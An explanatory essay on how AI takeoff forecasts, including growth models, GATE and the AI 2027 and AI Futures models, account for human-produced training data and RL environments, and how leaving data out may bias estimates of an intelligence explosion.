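# How AI takeoff forecasts treat human data and training environments

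## What takeoff forecasts predict and what training data they depend on

In AI forecasts, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forecasters disagree about how fast this would happen. Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one camp that expects AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, and another that expects the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, twenty, or longer.

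Part of that disagreement is about training data. Current AI models learn from material that people have made, including ordinary text, worked examples, judgements about which of two answers is better, and practice tasks with a marking scheme. Obtaining and improving this material is a large part of what AI companies do, and Transformer cites some guesses that data generation uses around 20% of their computing. Anyone who forecasts that AI systems will take over AI research is therefore assuming something about where this material will come from, even if they don't mention it.

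### The loop

Takeoff forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) describe a loop in which a more capable model supplies more cognitive labour for research, that labour improves AI software, and the improved software yields a more capable model. Their scenario starts with a company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the researcher and thinking at 30 times human speed.

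Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use "software" to mean nearly everything except computing hardware: the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, the tools and programs around it, and the techniques for getting good data. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better software alone, while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Forecasters single this case out because a software feedback loop doesn't have to wait years for new chip factories to be built.

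Whether the loop speeds up depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before it. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. If a 1% improvement in AI software raises the pace at which it improves by more than 1%, with nothing added from outside, the growth rate keeps rising. If the pace rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls, even though better AI is still helping. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute (the amount of calculation that goes into research and training). They disagree with Good that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically lead to an intelligence explosion, because new ideas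 may get harder to find, or the loop may run short of something it needs, possibly training data.

The forecasts use three main measures of speed. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it counts both bigger computers and better software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, so "three years of progress" means a thousandfold increase. The research speedup is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. A company that makes 1.5 weeks' worth of progress in one week has a speedup of 1.5.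 Better data can also raise algorithmic efficiency, since a model that learns from better examples may need less compute to reach the same level. A good deal of "algorithmic" progress may therefore come from human work on data.

### What people supply

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across something like the whole internet. People wrote most of that text, but not to train AI. Next comes midtraining, a shorter stage that uses more carefully selected material. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and complete tasks. Human data, meaning the demonstrations, ratings and grading criteria that people produce to train AI models, matters mostly in midtraining and post-training.

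A demonstration is a record of somebody doing a task. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose under Project Mercury, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A step-by-step recording shows how a banker built the spreadsheet, which the finished file does not. In supervised fine-tuning, an AI model learns to reproduce those steps. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, report that this method is practical when good examples are easy to produce but attempts are hard to score reliably.

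Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on scores. The model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores come from preference ratings, in which a worker reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as scores. The AI company Anthropic still pays for this kind of work. Its published account of the model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues company policies, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's contract workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

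A grading rubric breaks a judgement into a list of criteria, which suits tasks with no single right answer. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a training run in which the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and another model checked every answer against every criterion. Criteria about the main purpose of the task had a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on severity, while criteria of another type could only subtract points. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. With one criterion at each weight and no penalties, an answer that missed only the 0.6 criterion would get 1.3 points out of 1.9, a reward of 0.68.

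Machines can also write rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small model on medical prompts, using machine-written rubrics to set the rewards, then tested whether the training had worked by grading the model on 500 unseen prompts with rubrics written by experts.

An RL environment combines a task, the tools to attempt it, and a grader that scores the attempt, though some people in the industry count the task separately. One example from Barber and Denain is a software project at a point when some of its automated tests fail. The environment provides an operating system and the project's files, the task is to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. Another of their examples is a replica of Excel, which might support hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw figures.

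Most of the people asked about prices said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. Writing a task requires knowledge of the field and a sense of what current models can do, because the difficulty has to be right. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail.

Environments also make it harder to separate what people supply from what AI supplies. A developer can keep a model's successful attempts and use them as examples in midtraining or fine-tuning. Those examples are synthetic data, meaning training data produced by an AI model, but people may have designed the exercise and written the grader.

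### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean several things. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay and co-wrote both papers on the software intelligence explosion, distinguishes them using a breakdown he credits to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that a developer needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding environments at the same level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means that it needs better examples of skills its data already covers. Harder coding environments or an expert's step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems would help, as would filtering out bad material. A shortage of coverage means that the developer has no data on some skill. Forethought gives the example of operating factory machines. Another example is the steps involved in building a financial model,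 if the developer has only finished models.

Davidson defines the "human-quality ceiling" as the quality of the best training data that can be drawn from human experts and the things they have built. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate falls below it, and one by a future superintelligence would lie above it. He admits that the concept is vague, but it is still useful because it separates improvements in data that a developer can pay for from those that require somebody or something to construct better data than people have ever produced.

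A gap in training data matters less when a learner is sample-efficient, meaning it needs little data to learn a skill. According to Transformer, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more to train its cars. An AI model as sample-efficient as the teenager could fill most gaps quickly, but current models can't, so their developers have to supply the missing data.

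A recurring point in takeoff forecasts is that AI companies have plenty of code to train on but far less material that shows research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Researchers publish their findings and code but rarely write down which ideas they dropped and why.

### Three phases

Davidson also divides AI progress into three phases, and a data shortage can hold back one phase but not another. In the first, companies keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research, meaning that a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The second is the software intelligence explosion, which happens inside a data centre and mainly improves AI's ability to do AI research. In the third, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of particular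 jobs across the economy from data about those jobs.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a co-author of that scenario, shows how far apart the last two phases can be. It describes a takeoff of about a year that ends with a data centre full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged". The essay treats their later effects on the rest of the world as a separate modelling problem.

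The missing data differs from phase to phase. While companies are still trying to automate AI research, Forethought considers shortages of quantity, quality and coverage all plausible. Limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. If skills learned through RL transfer poorly between tasks, developers may also have to create data for most parts of a researcher's job, by recording screens or building environments for one task after another. During the explosion, Davidson focuses on the lack of data that is better than human quality or covers techniques too new for anyone to have written about, and worries little about quantity. He expects these shortages to delay progress but not to stop it from accelerating. In broad deployment, the shortage is again one of coverage, this time of the work of accountants, nurses and machine operators.

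So forecasters who seem to contradict each other are often talking about different phases. A company could automate its own research without any record of how hospitals run, since the two have little data in common. A shortage of examples of research taste could delay the explosion by years, but we couldn't infer from that how fast the explosion would go once it began. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is mainly about AI that is superhuman in every field, so its claim is chiefly about the spread beyond the data centre. Reed made a separate, logically independent claim to Transformer that data will also slow the explosion itself, because AI has to master research before it can take it over.

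### Three treatments of data

Forecasters deal with human data and environments in roughly three ways. Some leave them out of the model, some have AI supply them early on, and some treat the need for outside data as a hard limit.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years. In their model, software progress depends on cognitive labour and compute for experiments. They treat data as part of the software that these inputs improve rather than as a separate input, and they do not model whether the improvement comes from synthetic data or new algorithms.

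In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI supplies much of the training data early on. In January 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain trains on large amounts of filtered synthetic data and pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves working through long tasks. By March, its AI has automated coding, so the company can "quickly churn out" training environments for the skills its models still lack, including research taste.

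Reed treats real-world data as a hard limit. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work outside coding, practice data is created only when AI systems do that work in the economy. By this argument, even if a data centre full of automated researchers improved its own software very quickly, it would not produce superintelligence in those fields until companies had deployed AI in them.

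## Growth models that leave data out

Most quantitative takeoff forecasts are based on one equation from the economics of innovation, which economists call the Jones model after a 1995 paper on how research raises an economy's productivity. Forecasters replace productivity with AI software. The equation has terms for research effort and for how far research has already come, but no term for training data.

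### The standard equation

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for research effort. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues start from, the percentage growth rate of A is

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team that has doubled algorithmic efficiency can improve it at only half its old percentage rate.

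A team of fixed size therefore slows down. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI, including Eth and Davidson's, have also found that past discoveries alone don't make new ones easy enough to keep progress accelerating.

Suppose a company runs AI systems as researchers on a fixed number of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of roughly twice as many researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A turns the right-hand side into A^(λ−β), which increases with A only if λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually write this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

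In practical terms, r is the number of times that efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If both have grown steadily, an analyst can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. Anything the analyst counts as growth in efficiency therefore raises the estimate of r.

Small differences in r matter a lot. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, r is 1.25. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 and the third about 9.1. With β at 1.25 instead, r is 0.8, the second doubling takes more than 14 months, and each later one takes longer than the last.

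The doubling times in the first case add up to less than eight years, which would mean infinitely many doublings in that time. This is impossible, so some modellers add a ceiling. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, multiplies the growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as software efficiency approaches a maximum. When efficiency is halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale, it improves at half the speed it otherwise would.

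The simple version also assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and multiply three quantities: the return to research (r), the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1. Their version allows a more capable model to be worth much more, or much less, than a larger number of copies of the old one.

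### How forecasters use it

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This "takeoff" ends roughly where the one in the software intelligence explosion papers begins.

His best guess was that the more advanced AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. He then simulated how quickly the largest training run would grow through better software, cheaper chips and higher spending. For software, he fitted a Jones-style equation to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He warned of "massive uncertainty" in the data on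 software progress.

With human investment alone, his full model took about 12 years to cover the distance. Help from AI shortened that to about five. He ran 10,000 simulations with different settings and got a median of about three years, with 80% of the results between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He expected the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year, mainly because AI systems doing research would increase the labour going into software more than tenfold.

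Davidson lists "data/environments" among the things he doesn't model. He thinks including them could make takeoff slower if they take a long time to increase, or faster if AI companies can produce them quickly. He suggests a fuller model might measure the distance in both compute and data, so that a company could cover it with more of either. Rising investment and automation would help with data as they do with compute. But he points out that high-quality data, unlike software and chips, wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

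His personal forecast is about 30% slower than the simulation. Gathering data is one of the reasons, along with delays in putting AI to work in research and in moving people to new jobs. He doesn't say how much of the 30% is due to data, so we can't use it to estimate how much leaving data out changes the forecast.

Human data work could, in principle, fit into this model as one of the research tasks that AI hasn't taken over yet. Davidson reasons that if AI does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Having far more AI workers than people on the automated half could raise output by up to another four times. But the doubling depends on people moving to the remaining tasks, and a machine-learning engineer can't easily replace an investment banker whose work the company needs to record.

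*GATE* uses nearly the same equation, with research spending in place of researchers. Its feedback loop is also longer. AI automates work, the economy grows, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Because software research enters the equation as spending, a user could count payments for training data as part of it. The equation would then treat a million dollars paid to doctors for worked examples the same as a million dollars spent testing a new architecture.

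The larger omission is that *GATE* makes the share of tasks AI can automate depend only on effective compute, whether or not anybody has recorded how to do those tasks. Once compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase raises the share by the same amount until it reaches 100%. For example, if a user sets full automation at 10,000 times the threshold, AI learns half of the remaining tasks in the first hundredfold increase.

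Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that leaving out data could make the model's predictions about automation too optimistic, especially for work that depends on physical experiments or on acting in the real world, where data is expensive to collect. It suggests adding data as an input that compute can't fully replace. It defends the simpler model by arguing that few things predict AI progress as well as compute does, after adjusting for better software. That defence is reasonable if data keeps improving alongside compute as it has in the past, but it is less helpful for forecasting a period when compute is roughly fixed and software improves much faster than before.

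*GATE* has no single headline forecast, because users choose the settings. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecasting project, *GATE*'s median settings lead to human-level AI in 2034. Davidson's model originally gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks. Compute and algorithmic progress have since grown faster than he expected, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that updating his model with newer figures for both moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. If part of the faster "algorithmic" progress came from buying better data, then data has already changed the forecast, even though the model doesn't include it.

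The two Forethought papers from 2025 apply the equation to the software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson predict algorithmic progress from human researchers, AI capability and compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden base their judgement about acceleration mostly on how quickly the compute AI models need for the same performance has fallen. Their probabilities imply a median of between three and ten years of progress in under a year.

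Neither paper has a separate variable for data, so a better training set counts as a software improvement, and more AI researchers should produce such improvements faster.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Analysts measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by taking two models that perform equally well on some test and comparing how much compute each one needed. If this year's model needed a third as much as last year's, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. They attribute the whole gain to "algorithms" because compute doesn't explain it. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, by taking the growth in output and subtracting the part that extra workers and machines explain.

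Suppose a company trains the same model twice with the same learning algorithm and the same compute. The first time, it uses unfiltered web text. The second time, it removes the worst pages and adds worked solutions by professional mathematicians. The second model does better at mathematics, so the company could have matched the first model's results with less compute. By the usual definition, algorithmic efficiency has gone up, although nobody has changed the algorithm.

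In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson says it is "quite plausible" that a large fraction of measured "algorithmic progress" (his scare quotes) comes from better data. He includes his own forecasts among those that have extrapolated the combined figure for algorithms and data.

Counting everything as efficiency is especially awkward for data on new skills. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that a single number for effective compute can't distinguish an improvement that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities from one that makes new abilities possible. It makes this point about new model architectures, but the same is true of data coverage. If a model hasn't been trained on the intermediate steps of a financial analysis, recordings of those steps might teach it something that ten times as much compute would not, so it's hard to say how much compute the recordings are equivalent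 to.

### How much of the progress is data?

Researchers don't even agree on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates. The estimates from Ho and colleagues (2024) and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) cover only pretraining, while those from Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho's 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, cover the whole process of building a model. The last column of the table below converts each rate into the time it takes for the required compute to halve.

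| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining | 1.5 times | 20.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining | 2.5 times | 9.1 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Entire process | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
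| Ho | Entire process | 10 times | 3.6 months |

The difference between the last two rows is large enough to determine whether a forecast predicts an intelligence explosion. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, an analyst who got an r of 1 from the lower figure would get about 1.8 from the higher one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of developers' compute use since 2024 are uncertain, which makes recent rates hard to estimate.

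The gap between the figures for pretraining and for the entire process is a poor measure of what human data contributes, even though demonstrations, rubrics and RL environments mostly come in after pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues' figure for the entire process is only slightly higher than Ho and colleagues' figure for pretraining, while Ho's figure for the entire process is far higher. Even a reliable figure for the gap would include better RL algorithms as well as better tasks to practise on.

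Millidge (2025) takes the strongest position on data, arguing that most algorithmic progress is data progress. If he is right, the high values of r in takeoff forecasts largely reflect companies getting better at finding, filtering and commissioning training material. That would still be real progress, and AI might be able to continue it. But we'd need a different argument to show that this progress would speed up once a company had millions of AI researchers.

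The main opposing argument, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues, is that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as having more data. If so, data won't become a bottleneck. For example, if progress doubles the value of every word in the training set, a developer can get the same result from half as many words. Forethought argues similarly against the idea that AI companies will run out of data during an explosion, on the grounds that software progress already means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data.

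This is a good answer to worries about quantity. I don't think it settles the question of quality, though, and neither does Davidson.

A developer can get more from each word of training text by improving the algorithm or by improving the text. Comparing published models can't easily separate the two, since developers usually change their data and algorithms at the same time. If the text has improved, the developer needs less of it but has spent more on its quality. So Ho and colleagues could be right that progress reduces the amount of data needed, while Millidge is right that better data produced most of that progress. Davidson himself writes for Forethought that it's unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become.

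Gundlach and colleagues' results complicate both positions. They find faster progress at frontier scale than at small scale, which suggests that some of the measured gain depends on training runs getting bigger, not purely on better data or better algorithms. That part of the gain might not continue if training compute stopped growing, even if data were plentiful.

### Extrapolating gains that experts helped to produce

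Over the past few years, AI companies have hired more researchers, bought more chips and paid for more expert work. An r estimated from those years reflects all three growing together. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour grows enormously, while the number of experts such as bankers, doctors and mathematicians stays about the same, and they still work at human speed.

The usual measures of research effort make it easy to overlook data. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into one measure of effort when they estimate the return to research. A contractor who writes grading criteria doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. Cunningham and colleagues do ask AI companies to publish the share of their research spending that goes to data, which would help show how much the measure leaves out.

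A growth model that leaves data out can overestimate how much AI will speed up progress. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that efficiency triples every year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 2 and better data a factor of 1.5. If AI then makes work on algorithms ten times faster but doesn't speed up work on data, algorithms improve by a factor of 1,024 in a year and data still by 1.5, for a total of about 1,500. That much progress would have taken 6.7 years at the old rate. A forecaster who treated all of the progress as algorithmic would have predicted ten years' worth of progress in that year.

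If data accounted for 80% of past progress (measured in doublings), the same calculation would give a speedup of only 2.8. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms keep working without better data. If they don't, the speedup would be even smaller.

A growth model that leaves data out can still forecast the right speed. AI researchers might filter text, write problems and build environments as readily as they improve algorithms, in which case the full tenfold speedup would be correct. But the model's users should know that they are assuming this, and that evidence about past growth in efficiency can't show whether it's true, because people were doing much of the data work at the time.

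In Burtsev's model (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026), whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on how much each gain in capability raises later research productivity, compared with how quickly further progress gets harder. More human effort or compute can speed up progress without changing that comparison. Fast progress that companies achieved partly by hiring more experts would therefore be weak evidence that progress could sustain itself without them.

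Davidson accepts the criticism for his own work, writing for Forethought that his forecasts have been "too aggressive" if improving data becomes much harder once the explosion starts. He also gives a reason to think the error might be small. In many areas, AI companies have already been moving from ordinary data towards the best that human experts can provide, and software progress in those areas plausibly hasn't slowed.

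## The AI Futures models and their unmodelled data adjustment

Growth models infer takeoff speed from past efficiency gains. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) relied more on their own judgement in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. They listed four levels of AI ability, from automated coding to superintelligence. They guessed how long human researchers would take to get from each level to the next, and how much AI help would shorten that time.

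They assume that a company reaches the first level in March 2027 and doesn't increase its training compute afterwards.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Years to the next milestone with human researchers only (80% interval) | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 |
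| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | July 2027 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any human | November 2027 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any human | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

In their simulation, the speedup rises gradually between milestones. Four years of human work takes nearly five months if the speedup climbs from 5 to 25. The 95 years of human work before superintelligence take about two months, because research is hundreds of times faster by then.

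The speedups are rough guesses. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times faster than the company's engineers, but experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones to try, so Kokotajlo and Lifland chose an overall speedup of 5. For the superhuman AI researcher, multiplying the speedups from each way it could help gave 417, which they thought was too high. They used 25 instead, mainly because of surveys of AI researchers.

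The step from 25 to 250 comes from a small survey of their friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The typical answer was that better research taste alone would make a company staffed by its best researchers 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such gaps above the best human, which multiplies the speed by 3.25 squared, or about 10.

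In December 2025, the AI Futures team added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Turning a coder into a researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master coding before research taste, partly because code is more plentiful and good synthetic examples are easier to produce. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be about as good as the best researchers, perhaps because its skills carry over. They gave a 55% chance that it would lack some research skills because its RL environments hadn't covered them. The company would then have to build new environments. In one, the AI might predict an experiment's result before it runs. In another, an AI whose training data ends six months ago might predict the most promising breakthroughs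 since then.

They guessed that human engineers would need about two years to design, build and test such environments, or about five if training in them also took much more compute. They assigned the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as research requiring an AI that learns from far less data or without reliable scores, and guessed that this would also take about five years.

They acknowledge that it "seems really hard" to get correct answers for grading research taste, and that this could be a major obstacle. But they argue that some coding tasks have the same problem, because no automated test can fully establish whether a program is clean and does what a scientist had in mind. A method that worked for those tasks might therefore also work for research with some tinkering.

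The supplement therefore takes training data for taste into account. Its assumption that AI would speed up the production of that data as much as everything else is more questionable. With a speedup rising from 5x to 25x, two years of building environments would take less than two and a half months. If experts spent half of those two years judging research at human speed, the job would take more than a year.

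A delay at this point also affects the later dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field has put in about ten years' worth of research at its 2025 pace. Another five years of human work, which would increase the total 1.5-fold, would bring AI up to the level of the best researcher. The next gap, to a superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as big, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years in the table.

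If the first gap took ten years instead of five, the same arithmetic would give 60 years for the next one, which the assumed speedups would shorten to about 11 months instead of less than four. Slow work on training data would therefore lengthen the forecast for the next stage too, even if that stage had no data problem of its own.

For the last step, from AI research to every cognitive task, they expect many skills to transfer, "especially if trained in environments designed for teaching general skills". They treat this step as only about half as large as the jump from the best human researcher to a superintelligent one. This is an optimistic assumption about coverage, and they offer little evidence for it.

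### The objection about human data

Kokotajlo and Lifland also answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only some of its parts do. The objection is that if gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't make it faster, research as a whole can't go more than ten times faster.

They reply that AI can change which work researchers do as well as how fast they do it. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI couldn't speed it up, AI could still more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments, because each one would teach the company more. On human data, they add only that synthetic data will "likely ameliorate this bottleneck".

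The reply is convincing for experiments, but less so for data that a company can't do without. A company can get more from ten well-chosen experiments than from a hundred poor ones. But if an AI needs records of how scientists abandon bad ideas, somebody or something still has to produce them, even if choosing better experiments might reduce how many it needs.

Their definition of the speedup also makes the contribution of synthetic data hard to see, because the imaginary human-only team may still use a fixed AI model to generate training data without this counting as AI help. They say superhuman coders might add to the fivefold speedup by building richer and harder environments, but they don't estimate by how much.

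### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 they replaced this method with a single simulation of the whole period, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents in three stages.

The first stage, automating coding, ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecast extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests them. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the forecast relates task length to effective compute rather than to calendar time. The forecast date for the automated coder therefore moves later if companies' spending on compute slows down, and earlier if AI speeds up software research.

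The second stage, automating research taste, ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which in this model must match the best human researcher's taste but no longer has to be 30 times faster. How long this takes depends on how good the automated coder's taste already is, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

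The same equation applies in all three stages:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is the amount of experimental work the company completes, and it depends on coding labour and compute. Adding coders brings diminishing returns because they end up waiting for compute. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would make software progress only about 15 times faster. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of the same compute.

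That makes taste the most likely cause of a very fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project defines a "taste-only singularity" as the case where, once AI does all the research, better taste alone would make each doubling of the research speedup come sooner than the last. This happens when m is greater than β, where m measures how much taste improves as software becomes more efficient, and β measures how much accumulated research it takes to make software more efficient.

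With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. A tenfold gain in software efficiency makes taste about 1.8 times better (10 to the power of 0.248) but requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research. Because taste improves by a smaller factor than the required research grows, each doubling of the speedup takes about 20% longer than the one before. In the older *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

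The settings are uncertain enough that 38% of the simulations have a taste-only singularity. Takeoff can also be fast without one, because the new model includes compute growth and the remaining gains from coding.

According to the AI Futures Project, most of the change from the old model comes from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The estimate combines surveys about the gap between median and top researchers with data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland told AXRP that almost nobody had publicly studied how fast taste improves.

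Using other measures may make the estimate too optimistic. AI developers can measure progress on skills that somebody has found a way to score, and they often train for those skills. Research taste is hard to score, so AI could take longer to get from average to excellent at it than at other skills.

### If data lags behind algorithms

The AI Futures Model doesn't track data separately. Lifland told AXRP that effective compute accounts for more efficient algorithms and more efficient data together. In the AI Futures Project's post, he acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. If AI makes algorithms improve ten times faster, the model treats data as improving ten times faster too. He notes that data could hold progress back more or less than the model assumes.

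While companies are still automating coding, a lag in data would matter only moderately, because compute is growing too. Suppose that half of the growth in effective compute comes from bigger training runs and half from software, and that data accounts for 40% of the software half. Data then accounts for 20% of the total growth. If data improved at half its old rate, effective compute would grow 10% more slowly, and a five-year wait for the automated coder would become about five and a half years. If data stopped improving, the wait would be six and a quarter years.

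That calculation treats better data as interchangeable with more compute, so it would be too optimistic if the data shortage were a lack of coverage. The past trend in task length already reflects whatever harder coding environments companies have built, so extrapolating it assumes they'll keep finding ways to build harder ones.

Automating research taste is more vulnerable to a data shortage than automating coding, because good data on taste is scarcer. Data could keep up overall while data on taste lags behind. AI would then gain less taste from each improvement in effective compute, which means a lower m. The automated coder could arrive on schedule, write code for thousands of experiments, and still need people to choose which ones to run.

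In the intelligence explosion, a lag in data could determine whether progress accelerates at all. Progress accelerates if the ratio m/β, which plays the same role as r in the growth models, is greater than 1. Suppose data has contributed 30% of past software progress and then stops improving, while algorithms keep improving as before. The same research then produces only 70% as much software progress, so m/β falls to 70% of its old value.

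The table applies this to the AI Futures Model's median settings and to the two values of r that the older model used at different points.

| Settings | r if data keeps pace | r if data stops, having contributed 30% of past progress | Past contribution above which a stop ends acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, median | 0.79 | 0.55 | No acceleration to begin with |
| *AI 2027* model, lower value | 1.56 | 1.09 | 36% |
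| *AI 2027* model, higher value | 2.77 | 1.94 | 64% |

With an r of 2.77, the acceleration could continue despite a large data shortage. At 1.56, a shortage could end it if data contributed a bit more than a third of past progress. That share is well within the range of opinion on how much "algorithmic" progress actually came from data.

The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. If data contributed 30% of past progress and AI then improved it twice as fast as algorithms, the median r in the AI Futures Model would rise from 0.79 to about 1.02, just enough for taste alone to produce acceleration. Assuming that data progress stops completely is also extreme, since AI would presumably improve some of the data.

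### Lifland's adjustment

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved it to mid-2032 in his final forecast. He did this mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and for data bottlenecks that it leaves out.

He writes that modelling data would probably lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He doesn't say in the post how much of the extra year and a half is due to data, but he links to a longer list of the adjustments he considered. His worry about unknown mistakes came from experience with the earlier model, which put the superhuman coder in December 2028. He overrode that date with 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

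For takeoff, he adjusted in the opposite direction. He raised the chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year from 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%. His main reasons were that AI would also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that companies would shift to research that needs less compute. He thought unknown mistakes, taken alone, would make takeoff slower than the model predicts, but that these considerations outweighed them. He doesn't mention data among his main reasons.

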